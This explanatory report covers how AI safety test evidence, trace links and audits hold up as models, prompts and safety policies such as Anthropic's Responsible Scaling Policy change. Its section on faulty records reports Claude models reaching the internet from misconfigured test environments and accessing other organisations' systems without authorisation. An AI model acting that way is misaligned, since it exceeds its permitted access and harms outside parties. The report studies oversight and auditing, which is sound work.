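At a hypothetical price of 2 cents per conversation, including automatic grading, 600,000 conversations would cost $12,000. If a pharmacist also checked the grading of one conversation in a hundred, at a minute each, that would add 100 hours of work.

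Writing the questions would take far longer. At two minutes each, 3,000 questions for each of 40 requirements would take 4,000 hours. The pharmacy could reuse them for later versions if no editor had used them to revise the prompt. Software could write many of them, but they could not just be rewordings of a few originals.

The figure of 600,000 also assumes no failures, which is unrealistic. Suppose the assistant breaks each requirement only once in 10,000 conversations, ten times better than the target. R7 would then have a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 conversations without a failure. But across all 40 requirements, the pharmacy should expect 12 failures per model version, and the chance of none is about six in a million.

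The pharmacy therefore needs to decide before testing how many failures it will accept. Allowing one failure while keeping the 0.1% ceiling takes about 4,750 runs per requirement. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 conversations would then pass 92% of the time. Deciding afterwards would be misleading, because the pharmacy could keep adding runs until the numbers looked acceptable.

The 95% confidence applies to each requirement separately. If all 40 failure rates were exactly 0.1%, about two of the 40 tests would still show no failures by chance. To be 95% confident in all 40 ceilings at once, the pharmacy would need about 6,700 clean runs per requirement, or 1.3 million for all 40 requirements over five versions.

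Testing each requirement in proportion to the possible harm could reduce the total number of runs. If ten requirements got 3,000 runs each and the other 30 got 300 each, each model version would need 39,000 runs and five versions would need 195,000. Some conversations could also count towards more than one requirement. For example, a parent's question about a dose can test both R7 and the tone requirement, R31.

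### When an old result can be reused

Evidence is safest to reuse when it does not depend on the part that changed. If the pharmacy moved its dose calculations into ordinary code, its tests of that code would still apply after a change of model. The pharmacist's review of the dose tables would also still apply, and usually the pharmacist's judgement that T7 suits R7 would too.

Results from conversations with the old model are harder to carry over. One option is to run a smaller test on the new model and, if it goes well, keep relying on the larger test of the old one. Suppose the old model passed 3,000 questions and the new one passes 300. The new runs alone support a failure-rate ceiling of 1%, compared with 0.1% for the old model. They can show that the new model is not drastically worse, but not that its failure rate is still below 0.1%.

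The pharmacy could give the old runs partial credit. If it counted each one as a tenth of a new run, the 3,000 old passes would count as 300, and together with the 300 new ones they would support a ceiling of 0.5%. Keeping the ceiling at 0.1% would take 2,700 new runs instead of 300. The one-tenth is a guess about how similar the two models are, and the ceiling depends on it, so the pharmacy should record who made the guess and why.

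Developers of the most capable models have also used the size of a change to decide when to reassess. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the 2024 version of the policy called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power combined with gains in efficiency) or six months of accumulated improvements after a model's initial training. The previous interval was three months, which Anthropic found pushed teams towards frequent evaluations instead of thorough ones.

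A rule like that suits broad abilities, which tend to grow with the resources behind a model, but it suits R7 much less well. If a supplier trained its model to ask fewer follow-up questions, the training might use very little computing power, yet the assistant could stop asking for weights the same day.

### A new prompt

Rewording clause 12 affects two of R7's links. Somebody has to reread the clause to see whether it still serves R7, and the pharmacy has to run T7 again because the configuration has changed. Edits elsewhere in the prompt, such as a new instruction to answer in a single message, can also make the assistant less likely to ask for weights.

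The link from R7 to clause 12 shows only what the pharmacy intended. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) separates two assumptions behind attempts to regulate AI through its prompts: that reading a prompt reveals what its developer wants the system to do, and that writing a rule into the prompt makes the system obey it. Clause 12 is good evidence of the pharmacy's intent, but only a test such as T7 can provide evidence that the system obeys the clause.

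Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found conflicting claims about the second assumption. Some studies report fewer unsafe replies when values are stated explicitly. Others report that models remain unsafe for some uses despite explicit safety instructions, or that they follow built-in values such as helpfulness more reliably than user-defined values. The claims come from different models and tasks, so they don't show how often a clause like clause 12 fails. But they are reason enough for a reviewer not to approve an edit to that clause just by reading the new wording.

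The review also describes a "prompt stack", in which the model's supplier, the developer of an application and its users all give instructions, with the supplier's taking priority. These parties often can't see all of each other's instructions. If the supplier added a rule against unnecessary questions, the pharmacy's assistant might ask for weights less often even though the pharmacy's own prompt hadn't changed. Running T7 regularly might reveal the problem, but comparing versions of clause 12 would not.

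Developers often don't explain their prompt edits. In *Prompting in the Wild* (2025), Tafreshipour, Imani and colleagues examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 GitHub projects and found that only 21.9% were documented in commit messages, the notes programmers attach to each saved change. At that rate, the pharmacy would have explanations for about five of its 25 revisions a year. The researchers also found that changes could introduce logical inconsistencies into a prompt.

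That figure may overstate the problem, since developers can explain a change elsewhere, and many of these projects had no safety requirements to meet. GitHub also keeps the old and new wording even if nobody explains the edit, so the pharmacy could still match each result to the right prompt. But a reviewer would have to guess the purpose of an unexplained change. The reviewer would want to reread R7 and its hazard if an editor softened clause 12 because parents found the question annoying, but might only need to reread the clause if the editor just wanted to save space.

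An unauthorised edit is worse than an authorised one, because the records describe a prompt that customers are no longer using. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said someone had changed the prompt early on 14 May to direct Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said the change broke company policy and bypassed the usual review. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

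The same kind of edit at the pharmacy would not have shown up in its matrix. R7 would still have linked to the approved clause 12, and the results would still have matched the approved configuration. A fingerprint would have revealed the change only if the build had computed it from the prompt that the live system sends to the model, not from the approved file.

Releasing edits in monthly batches would roughly halve the number of times the pharmacy had to retest its prompt. It would also make a failure harder to trace to one edit, so the pharmacy might have to rerun the failed test with each edit removed in turn. Urgent safety fixes should not wait for the next batch.

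### A new policy

A change of policy can weaken evidence without changing anything the assistant does. Suppose the pharmacy's policy defines a child as anyone under 12, and all 300 of T7's questions concern children under 12. The pharmacy then raises the limit to 16. T7's result still holds for the current configuration, but it provides no evidence about 12- to 15-year-olds. If they account for a fifth of the conversations that R7 now covers, the ceiling on R7's failure rate rises from 1% to about 21%, because the assistant might fail in all of those conversations.

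Narrowing the policy also weakens the evidence, though much less. If the pharmacy lowered the age limit to 10, and 60 of the questions were about 10- and 11-year-olds, only 240 would still be relevant, and the ceiling would rise to 1.25%.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Such definitions can change quickly. Anthropic released five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, an average of one every five weeks.

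| Version | In effect from | Main change for somebody holding older evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Rewrote the whole policy |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Reworded the threshold for automating AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Gave a trust that oversees the company more say over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the threshold for automating AI research again |

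The threshold for automating AI research kept the name "Automated R&D in key domains" as its definition changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defined it as the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) instead compared progress with the pace the company would expect today without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 added a second comparison, with the fastest pace over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

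The same measurement can give different answers under these definitions. Suppose researchers could score AI progress in points, and it averaged 8 points a year from 2018 to 2024. The fastest sustained pace without AI's help was 10. Progress today is 12 points a year, but would be 6 without AI, perhaps because other sources of improvement are running out.

| Version | Pace required | Does a pace of 12 reach it? |
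|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 16 (twice 8) | No |
| 3.1 | 12 (twice 6) | Yes |
| 3.4 | 20 (twice 10, which is more than twice 6) | No |

The table leaves out some conditions. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 also require it to be plausible that AI's own contribution explains much of the doubling. Under both versions, the threshold can also be met if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The example is still close to the case that led to the July revision, which Anthropic made to exclude situations where overall progress was constant or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI.

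An auditor can't rely on a company's description of a change to decide whether old evidence needs another look. In its online log of updates, Anthropic (2026) called the April changes minor and said that neither significantly altered the policy's substance. The policy's changelog describes them as mostly clarifications but acknowledges "some substantive changes" to this threshold. Both descriptions may fairly reflect what the company intended, but anyone with an evaluation from March would still need to compare the old and new definitions.

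The revised weapons threshold requires a model to provide more help but sets a lower bar for damage. Until May, it covered models that could significantly help groups, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It now covers models that could replace the scarce specialists otherwise needed to cause damage comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19. An old finding that a model had crossed the threshold might no longer hold, because significant help is not enough under the new wording. A finding that a model had not crossed it might also be out of date if the evaluators considered only damage far worse than that of COVID-19. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other ways a model could help.

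A third threshold changed its name from "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" in version 3.1 to "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" in version 3.4, but kept the same definition. A script that looked up thresholds by name would get all three wrong, reporting this link as broken and the other two as sound. Giving every clause a permanent number and every definition its own version number would prevent these errors.

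Completely rewriting a policy can leave a recent finding tied to a clause that no longer exists. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned full automation of a junior AI researcher's work. It added that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with one about compressing two years of progress.

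The old finding does not settle whether a model meets the new threshold, since a model could double the pace of research by speeding up most tasks without fully automating anyone's job. METR made a related criticism of the February risk report, which it thought overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. The evaluators' data might still be useful, but someone would have to make a new argument connecting it to the new threshold.

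Version 3.0 also changed what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version in 2023 set required safeguards for each level of capability and committed the company to pausing if it could not implement them. Since February, the policy has instead called for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, and Anthropic treats its industry-wide recommendations as goals that it can't promise to meet alone. Evidence that a company installed every safeguard on an old list could form part of such an argument but would not be enough on its own.

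The policy appears unchanged since July, as Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December 2026. But the company's roadmap has changed. The policy sets the company a goal of outperforming outside participants in its bug bounty programmes at finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this goal on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October. The archive preserves the goal's original wording and target date, so an auditor can still check the result against them.

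Anthropic makes such comparisons fairly easy. For each of the four revisions since February, it publishes a redline, a copy that marks every change from the previous version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on policy changes since the previous report and lists both revised thresholds. Readers of successive risk reports can at least tell which conclusions to compare with care.

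OpenAI's changes in 2026 were less gradual. In August it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI thought it no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a recent security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach the framework's critical level for cyberattacks.

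Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet that level. An auditor who reads that finding after the rewrite will need to know which definition of "critical" OpenAI applied. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was also still developing a framework for the safety documentation it thinks developers should be required to have before continuing major training runs.

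A complete rewrite of a document puts every link to the old version in doubt at once, while small revisions affect fewer links but are easier to miss, especially when a clause keeps its name. The timing of a change also matters. Mowshowitz expects developers to alter a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that they should need much stronger reasons to change a rule when an event is about to test it. Outsiders could judge the timing only if the developer published when it ran each evaluation and when it changed the definition.

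### When the law requires another look

Legal rules can require a reassessment after certain changes. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

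If the pharmacy's assistant were a high-risk system, letting it diagnose illnesses would clearly be a substantial modification, while correcting a comma clearly would not. A new model version is harder to classify because the pharmacy may need to test it to find out whether it affects compliance. The pharmacy would then need its links and tests to decide whether the law required a new assessment.

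The FDA, the US medical regulator, lets manufacturers get some changes authorised in advance. A maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. According to the FDA's guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

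The pharmacy's version of such a plan might require 4,750 new questions for R7 when the model changes, and allow no more than one failure. It would list the results the pharmacy could carry over and those it had to replace. Setting these rules in advance would prevent the pharmacy from choosing more lenient ones after seeing the results. The plan would be less help with unexpected changes, such as a supplier withdrawing a model at short notice.

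California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model.

SB 53 would not necessarily apply to every revision described above. Anthropic says it deals with SB 53's requirements in separate documents, so a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy need not change the framework that the law covers. Having to publish a new framework also doesn't oblige a developer to repeat old evaluations. The developer could reword a threshold, explain why, and keep citing a result obtained under the previous definition, although others could notice this by comparing the published versions.

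### Measuring how much evidence survives

Setting a sensible rule for reusing test evidence requires knowing how often an update overturns an old conclusion. Researchers could measure this by following several AI systems through ten real updates each. Before and after every update, they would run the full set of tests and record whether the system met the limit for each requirement. The survival rate would be the share of earlier passes that were still passes after the update.

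Model replies vary from run to run, so some conclusions would change even if the system did not. To measure this, the researchers would also test the old configuration twice. If 4% of passes became failures between those two runs and 10% did after an update, the update would probably account for about six of those ten percentage points. To separate the effects of model and prompt, they would test each new model with the old prompt, each new prompt with the old model, and both together.

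The tests would have to be large enough to detect rare failures. Suppose an update raised R7's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. A run of 300 questions would still show no failures 22% of the time, and the old evidence would wrongly appear to be still valid. With 3,000 questions, the researchers could expect about three failures before the update and 15 after it.

Policy changes need a different procedure, because rerunning the assistant won't show whether an old test fits a new definition. Reviewers would read each old result alongside either the original clause or the revised one, without knowing which was current, and judge whether the result supported it. Comparing the answers for the two clauses would show how much of the evidence no longer held after the rewording. Anthropic's redlines would suit a first attempt, since they mark both large and small changes.

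The researchers should also record what a developer would have known before retesting: the size of the edit, which clauses it touched and whether the supplier had announced a new model. If those facts predicted which results survived an update, the pharmacy could save most of its 600,000 runs for the updates most likely to overturn results. If one-word edits overturned results nearly as often as new models did, the pharmacy would have to retest after every change or accept a looser ceiling.

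## What an auditor can conclude from trace links

The pharmacy's staff know what changed between two configurations because they made the changes, but an outside auditor has to work this out from the records, usually in a few days, and then decide what those records prove. Trace links help much more with some of an auditor's questions than with others.

| Question | What trace links can show | What else the auditor needs |
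|---|---|---|
| Did the pharmacy consider every requirement? | Which requirements have a test or a recorded decision, and which have neither | A way to find requirements that nobody wrote |
| Which evidence did it rely on at release? | The results a reviewer accepted, if somebody recorded them at the time | The reviewer's reasons |
| Is that evidence still current? | Whether the tested configuration matches the one on file | Proof of what is really running, and a judgement that the test still fits |
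| Is the assistant safe? | Which safety claims have no support | Good tests, a complete list of hazards and a decision about how much risk is acceptable |

Coverage is the easiest to check, because a script can go through all 40 rows of the matrix and the auditor doesn't have to sample. An empty row is not always a fault. The pharmacy may have decided that R22, which concerns opening hours, needs no test set because a member of staff checks the hours every month. Without a link to that decision, the auditor can't tell it from an oversight. If R22 links to the decision, with its date and reason, the auditor can see that somebody considered the requirement and can challenge the reason.

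The auditor needs records from the time of the approval to find out which evidence the pharmacy relied on. Today's matrix links R7 to T7, but the reviewer who approved C0 in March relied on T11. Ojewale and colleagues say that organisations investigating a harm often can't tell which version was live, who approved it or why somebody changed it, because the details are spread across configuration files, experiment records and email threads. They want the record to cover waivers and emergency fixes too, which an auditor might not think to ask about.

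An auditor has to make several comparisons to check whether evidence is current. If test T7 was run on configuration C1 but customers are using C9, the result is out of date unless the pharmacy can justify applying it to C9. If the configurations match, the auditor still has to check that T7 covers the current wording of requirement R7 and the assistant's current abilities.

The assistant could do well on all of these checks and still be unsafe. T7's 300 passes are compatible with as many as 100 breaches of R7 a month, and the worst hazard may be one that nobody thought of. A pharmacy with chaotic records may also have a safe assistant.

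Good links are therefore only weak evidence of safety, though bad ones can be a useful warning. Suppose 80% of assistants like this one are safe enough. Links are in order for 90% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones, because teams that are careful about safety tend to be careful about links too. Finding the links in order raises the chance that the assistant is safe from 80% to 86%, while finding them in disorder lowers it to 50%. These percentages are invented, but the pattern will hold wherever most teams can produce tidy records, whether or not their assistants are safe.

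### Testing a sample of 60 links

The pharmacy has only 60 links between requirements and test sets, so an auditor could read them all. A larger developer might have 2,000. Suppose the auditor draws 60 of these at random, reads the artefacts at both ends of each, and finds that every link is current. The rule of three, which set the ceiling on T7's failure rate, works here too:

3 ÷ 60 = 0.05

The auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the listed links are stale. In a list of 2,000, nearly 100 could still be stale. A sample with no stale links is also quite likely when the true share is below 5% but still worrying.

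| Share of listed links that are stale | Chance that all 60 in the sample are current |
|---|---|
| 1% | 55% |
| 3% | 16% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

Lowering the ceiling on the share of stale links to 1% would require checking about 300 links. At ten minutes each, that is 50 hours of reading instead of ten. The same sample gives a slightly lower ceiling when the list is short, because it covers more of the total. If there were only 200 links and all 60 in the sample were current, the ceiling would be eight stale links, or 4%.

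One stale link in the sample raises the ceiling to just under 8%. The test becomes weaker if the developer keeps fixing the stale links found and having the auditor draw another 60. If 5% of links are stale, a single sample has a 5% chance of containing no stale links, but the chance that at least one of five samples contains none is 21%. The auditor should report every sample, including those that failed.

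The auditor should also choose the links, and finalise the list before telling the developer which ones to produce. Otherwise the developer could repair those 60 and leave the rest. An auditor who recognises only two out of three stale links can conclude only that at most about 7% of links are stale, rather than 5%.

A random sample gives a link about opening hours the same weight as a link about overdoses. If ten of the 2,000 links concern fatal hazards, a random sample of 60 has a 74% chance of including none of them. It would make more sense to read all ten and then draw 60 at random from the others.

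The result also goes out of date as the developer makes new releases. At the hypothetical rate of 3% per release used earlier, a ceiling of 5% would rise to about 21% after six releases if nobody repaired any links. A developer that releases every two weeks would reach 21% in three months.

### Finding links that are not on the list

An auditor can't find missing links by sampling the list. The manufacturers whose FDA submissions lacked required links could have passed this test if all their recorded links were current. A developer could also improve its result by deleting doubtful links before the audit. The auditor therefore also has to start from other places and work back towards the evidence.

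An auditor can start from a requirement, such as R7. Before opening the matrix, the auditor asks what could cause a breach and looks for a clause and a test that deal with each cause. The auditor may decide that R7 is affected by clause 3, which tells the assistant to assume that customers are asking about themselves. If the matrix doesn't link the two, either the matrix has a gap or the auditor has misunderstood the prompt. The editor can probably tell which in a few minutes.

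An auditor can often learn more from incidents. Suppose a parent complains that on 3 November the assistant gave a child's dose without asking the child's weight. The auditor would look up which configuration was live that day, find the requirement that the reply breached, and then find the test result that had led the pharmacy to expect the assistant to meet it. If nobody recorded the live configuration, the pharmacy needs better logs. If no requirement covers the reply, it needs a new requirement. If T7 passed 300 times on that configuration, the parent may have met a rare failure that can still occur after 300 passes, or may have asked in a way unlike any of T7's questions.

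The auditor should also start from the live system, by taking the prompt it actually sends to the model, rather than the approved copy, and looking up each clause in the matrix. A clause with no links may be there for no good reason. A clause missing from the approved copy is more serious, because it means somebody has changed the prompt without approval.

These searches can give a rough estimate of how many links are missing. Suppose the auditor finds 20 true links between requirements and test sets without consulting the matrix, and the matrix contains 18 of them. The matrix then probably contains about 90% of all true links, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. This estimate assumes that links the auditor finds are no more likely to be in the matrix than other links. It may be too high, since a relation that is obvious to an auditor was probably obvious to the pharmacy too.

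### What comparing rules with records has revealed

In October 2024, Anthropic published a short review of how well it had followed the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had compared its evaluations with the policy's requirements and found four shortcomings.

| What the policy called for | What Anthropic found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations every three months | The latest set was three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
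| Specified placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Staff had used other tasks without updating the policy | Removed an ambiguity about whether this was allowed |
| Evaluations that bring out what a model can do | Some lacked basic techniques for doing so | Began tracking these gaps systematically |
| A safety buffer for a sixfold increase in scale | Evaluations in one area were not designed to establish it | Noted in the policy that it could not yet predict buffers confidently |

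The three-day delay was probably the least important of these problems and the easiest to find, since anyone with the policy and two dates could have spotted it. The weak techniques matter more, because a test that doesn't bring out a model's abilities can make a dangerous model look harmless. Some of the evaluations lacked best-of-N, in which testers collect several answers and keep the best. A model that solves a task on 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. A matrix could correctly link the policy to an evaluation that used a single attempt, and only somebody who understood the test would see the problem.

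Anthropic judged that all four shortcomings posed minimal risk, and said that the delay and the new tasks had produced better evaluations. Both claims are plausible, but no outsider checked them for the review. In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded by changing or clarifying the policy. That may have been sensible, but an auditor who compared the old evaluations with the new policy would find fewer faults than Anthropic did. To judge what happened in 2024, an auditor needs the policy as it stood then, which Anthropic keeps online with its other dated versions.

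When METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, it found a subtler problem in how a public statement summarised the evidence behind it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

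The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at double the pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold, and it judged that the report understated the acceleration. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

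An auditor who checked only the link would probably have accepted Anthropic's public statement, since 1.97 is less than 2. But an estimate of 1.97 can't establish that the true figure is below 2 unless its error is smaller than 0.03, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. Besides checking that the evidence exists and is current, an auditor has to judge how strongly it supports the claim.

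METR could make this criticism because it had seen the private version and other unpublished data. Its readers can't check much of the basis for its conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to say when a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This compromise is useful because readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

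In an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps and contradictions in it, but they will struggle to discover that a clear and consistent statement is false. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators who work inside AI companies to have full editorial control and to disclose what access they had.

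### When the record itself is wrong

According to Anthropic's September 2026 account of a series of cybersecurity tests, the models' instructions described the test environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from such environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation.

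Perfect trace links would not have exposed this, because checking them only compares one record with another, not the description of the environment with the network itself. A test result could have been linked to the right model, tasks and latest description, and the description's fingerprint would have matched the file.

A false description can also affect many links at once. If all 25 of the pharmacy's test sets ran in an environment that its staff had described wrongly, an auditor could read 60 links, find them all current, and still miss the error. The test results would be genuine, but they would come from a different configuration than the one on file.

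Somebody has to check the record against the system itself to find such errors. Before a test, a script could try to reach an outside address from inside the environment and stop the run if it succeeded. Afterwards, the auditor could compare the description with network logs kept by a different team. If the pharmacy recorded that the assistant could not place orders during T7, the auditor could search the ordering system for purchases the assistant made during that test. One such order would prove the record wrong, but finding none would be weaker evidence that it was right, because the assistant may have been able to place orders and had no reason to.

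### The criticism that traceability becomes paperwork

People who have to produce trace links may care more about the links than about safety. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer had already decided. They cite the AI researcher Greenblatt, who argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. An older complaint in safety engineering is that finished safety cases become "shelf-ware", documents that nobody opens again.

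This could easily happen at the pharmacy. Its build might mark 60 links as suspect after an edit, with the release due at five o'clock, and the editor might confirm all 60 in ten minutes. That leaves ten seconds for each link, too little to read a clause and the questions that test it. The matrix would then contain 60 new confirmations and look better than before. An auditor could notice the problem from the time of each confirmation, but not from the finished matrix alone.

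Feakins and colleagues' remedy is to build the safety case throughout development instead of at the end. That would help, but it depends on developers wanting to do the work properly. A more modest defence of traceability is that outsiders can use a dated record to hold a developer to what it said, even if the developer wrote the record only because it had to.

In the dispute over Anthropic's research pace, somebody with no special access could test the developer's statement because the relevant definition was public and dated. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the written definition of that threshold with METR's findings and concluded that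 Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This sequence doesn't show that outside criticism changed the company's position.

Checking a developer against its own commitments achieves less if the developer doesn't have to respond. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 1,120 findings about the most capable AI models from 449 outside evaluations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these findings, 179 met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard that the company attributed to the finding.

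The true share of ignored findings may well be lower, because a company can fix a problem without announcing it or crediting whoever found it. But an outsider can't tell an unannounced fix from no fix. Another trace link would help, from each finding to the change that addressed it or to the developer's reason for making no change. Like an approval record, this link would need little upkeep.

### What the White House accord asks of records

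On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on the safety of the most capable models. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company should monitor its models during training and use. An internal team should confirm that the monitoring and other controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them. A committee of independent board members should receive their reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

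None of these commitments expressly requires trace links, logs or any other safety records. The closest is the commitment that the board committee will receive reports, but a report can be a summary with no links to its evidence. The accord does imply some record-keeping, because an auditor can't assess whether controls are "operating as intended" without knowing what the company intended. But a company could show the auditor a description written that week. The accord doesn't oblige it to keep superseded policies, a list of past configurations or the evidence behind each release.

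Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way of enforcing the accord. In December the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each should hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by the end of January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

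As Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord also doesn't define the qualifications or independence an auditor needs, or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is correct. It also applies to scope. An auditor who agreed to look only at the pharmacy's tone requirement could write a favourable report that customers might take as an endorsement of the whole assistant.

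Desai welcomes a new service that combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly testing is frequent for an audit, but the pharmacy releases a new version every two weeks, so five or six configurations would go untested between visits. The auditor would need records to conclude anything about those.

The January standards would be a good place to fill the gap. They could require each company to keep a dated list of live configurations, the evidence a reviewer accepted for each release, every version of its safety policies, and a list of incidents and how it responded to each. An auditor with these records could at least find out what the company relied on and whether it still applied. The auditor would still need access to the models and staff to check that the records were true.

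### How to measure whether audits help

The Belfer Center's researchers counted public responses to evaluations. Those counts don't measure whether an audit finds the faults that matter or makes a system safer, but an experiment could test both.

Researchers would build a realistic safety file for an assistant like the pharmacy's, along with a working copy of the assistant, and plant faults in them:

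- a link to a clause that an editor has since weakened
- a requirement with no test
- a test set such as T11, which can't expose the breach it is supposed to detect
- a result filed under the wrong configuration
- an environment described as isolated that is really connected to the internet

The researchers would randomly assign auditors to receive the documents without trace links, the same documents with links, or the documents with links and access to the assistant. All auditors would have the same number of hours. Some would receive a file with no planted faults so that the researchers could count false alarms, and no auditor would know how many faults to expect.

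The researchers should report the results for each fault separately, because a single score would hide which faults the links help auditors find. Links ought to help auditors find the untested requirement quickly. But they might make the false description of the environment harder to find, if auditors stop looking once they see a complete matrix. If 30% of auditors without links found a particular fault and 60% of those with links did, the researchers would need about 42 auditors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

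To find out whether audits make systems safer, researchers would need to study real developers. They could recruit teams that run similar assistants, audit a randomly chosen half immediately, and audit the rest six months later. Just before the later audits, they would test every assistant on questions that neither the teams nor the auditors had seen. Detecting a fall in the breach rate from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,700 independent conversations in each half. Automated testing makes that practical, but the conversations would have to come from many teams, since one unusually careful team could otherwise account for the whole difference. The researchers should also record whether each team fixed what its auditor found. If audited assistants were no safer, they could then tell whether the auditors had missed the important faults or the developers had failed to fix them.
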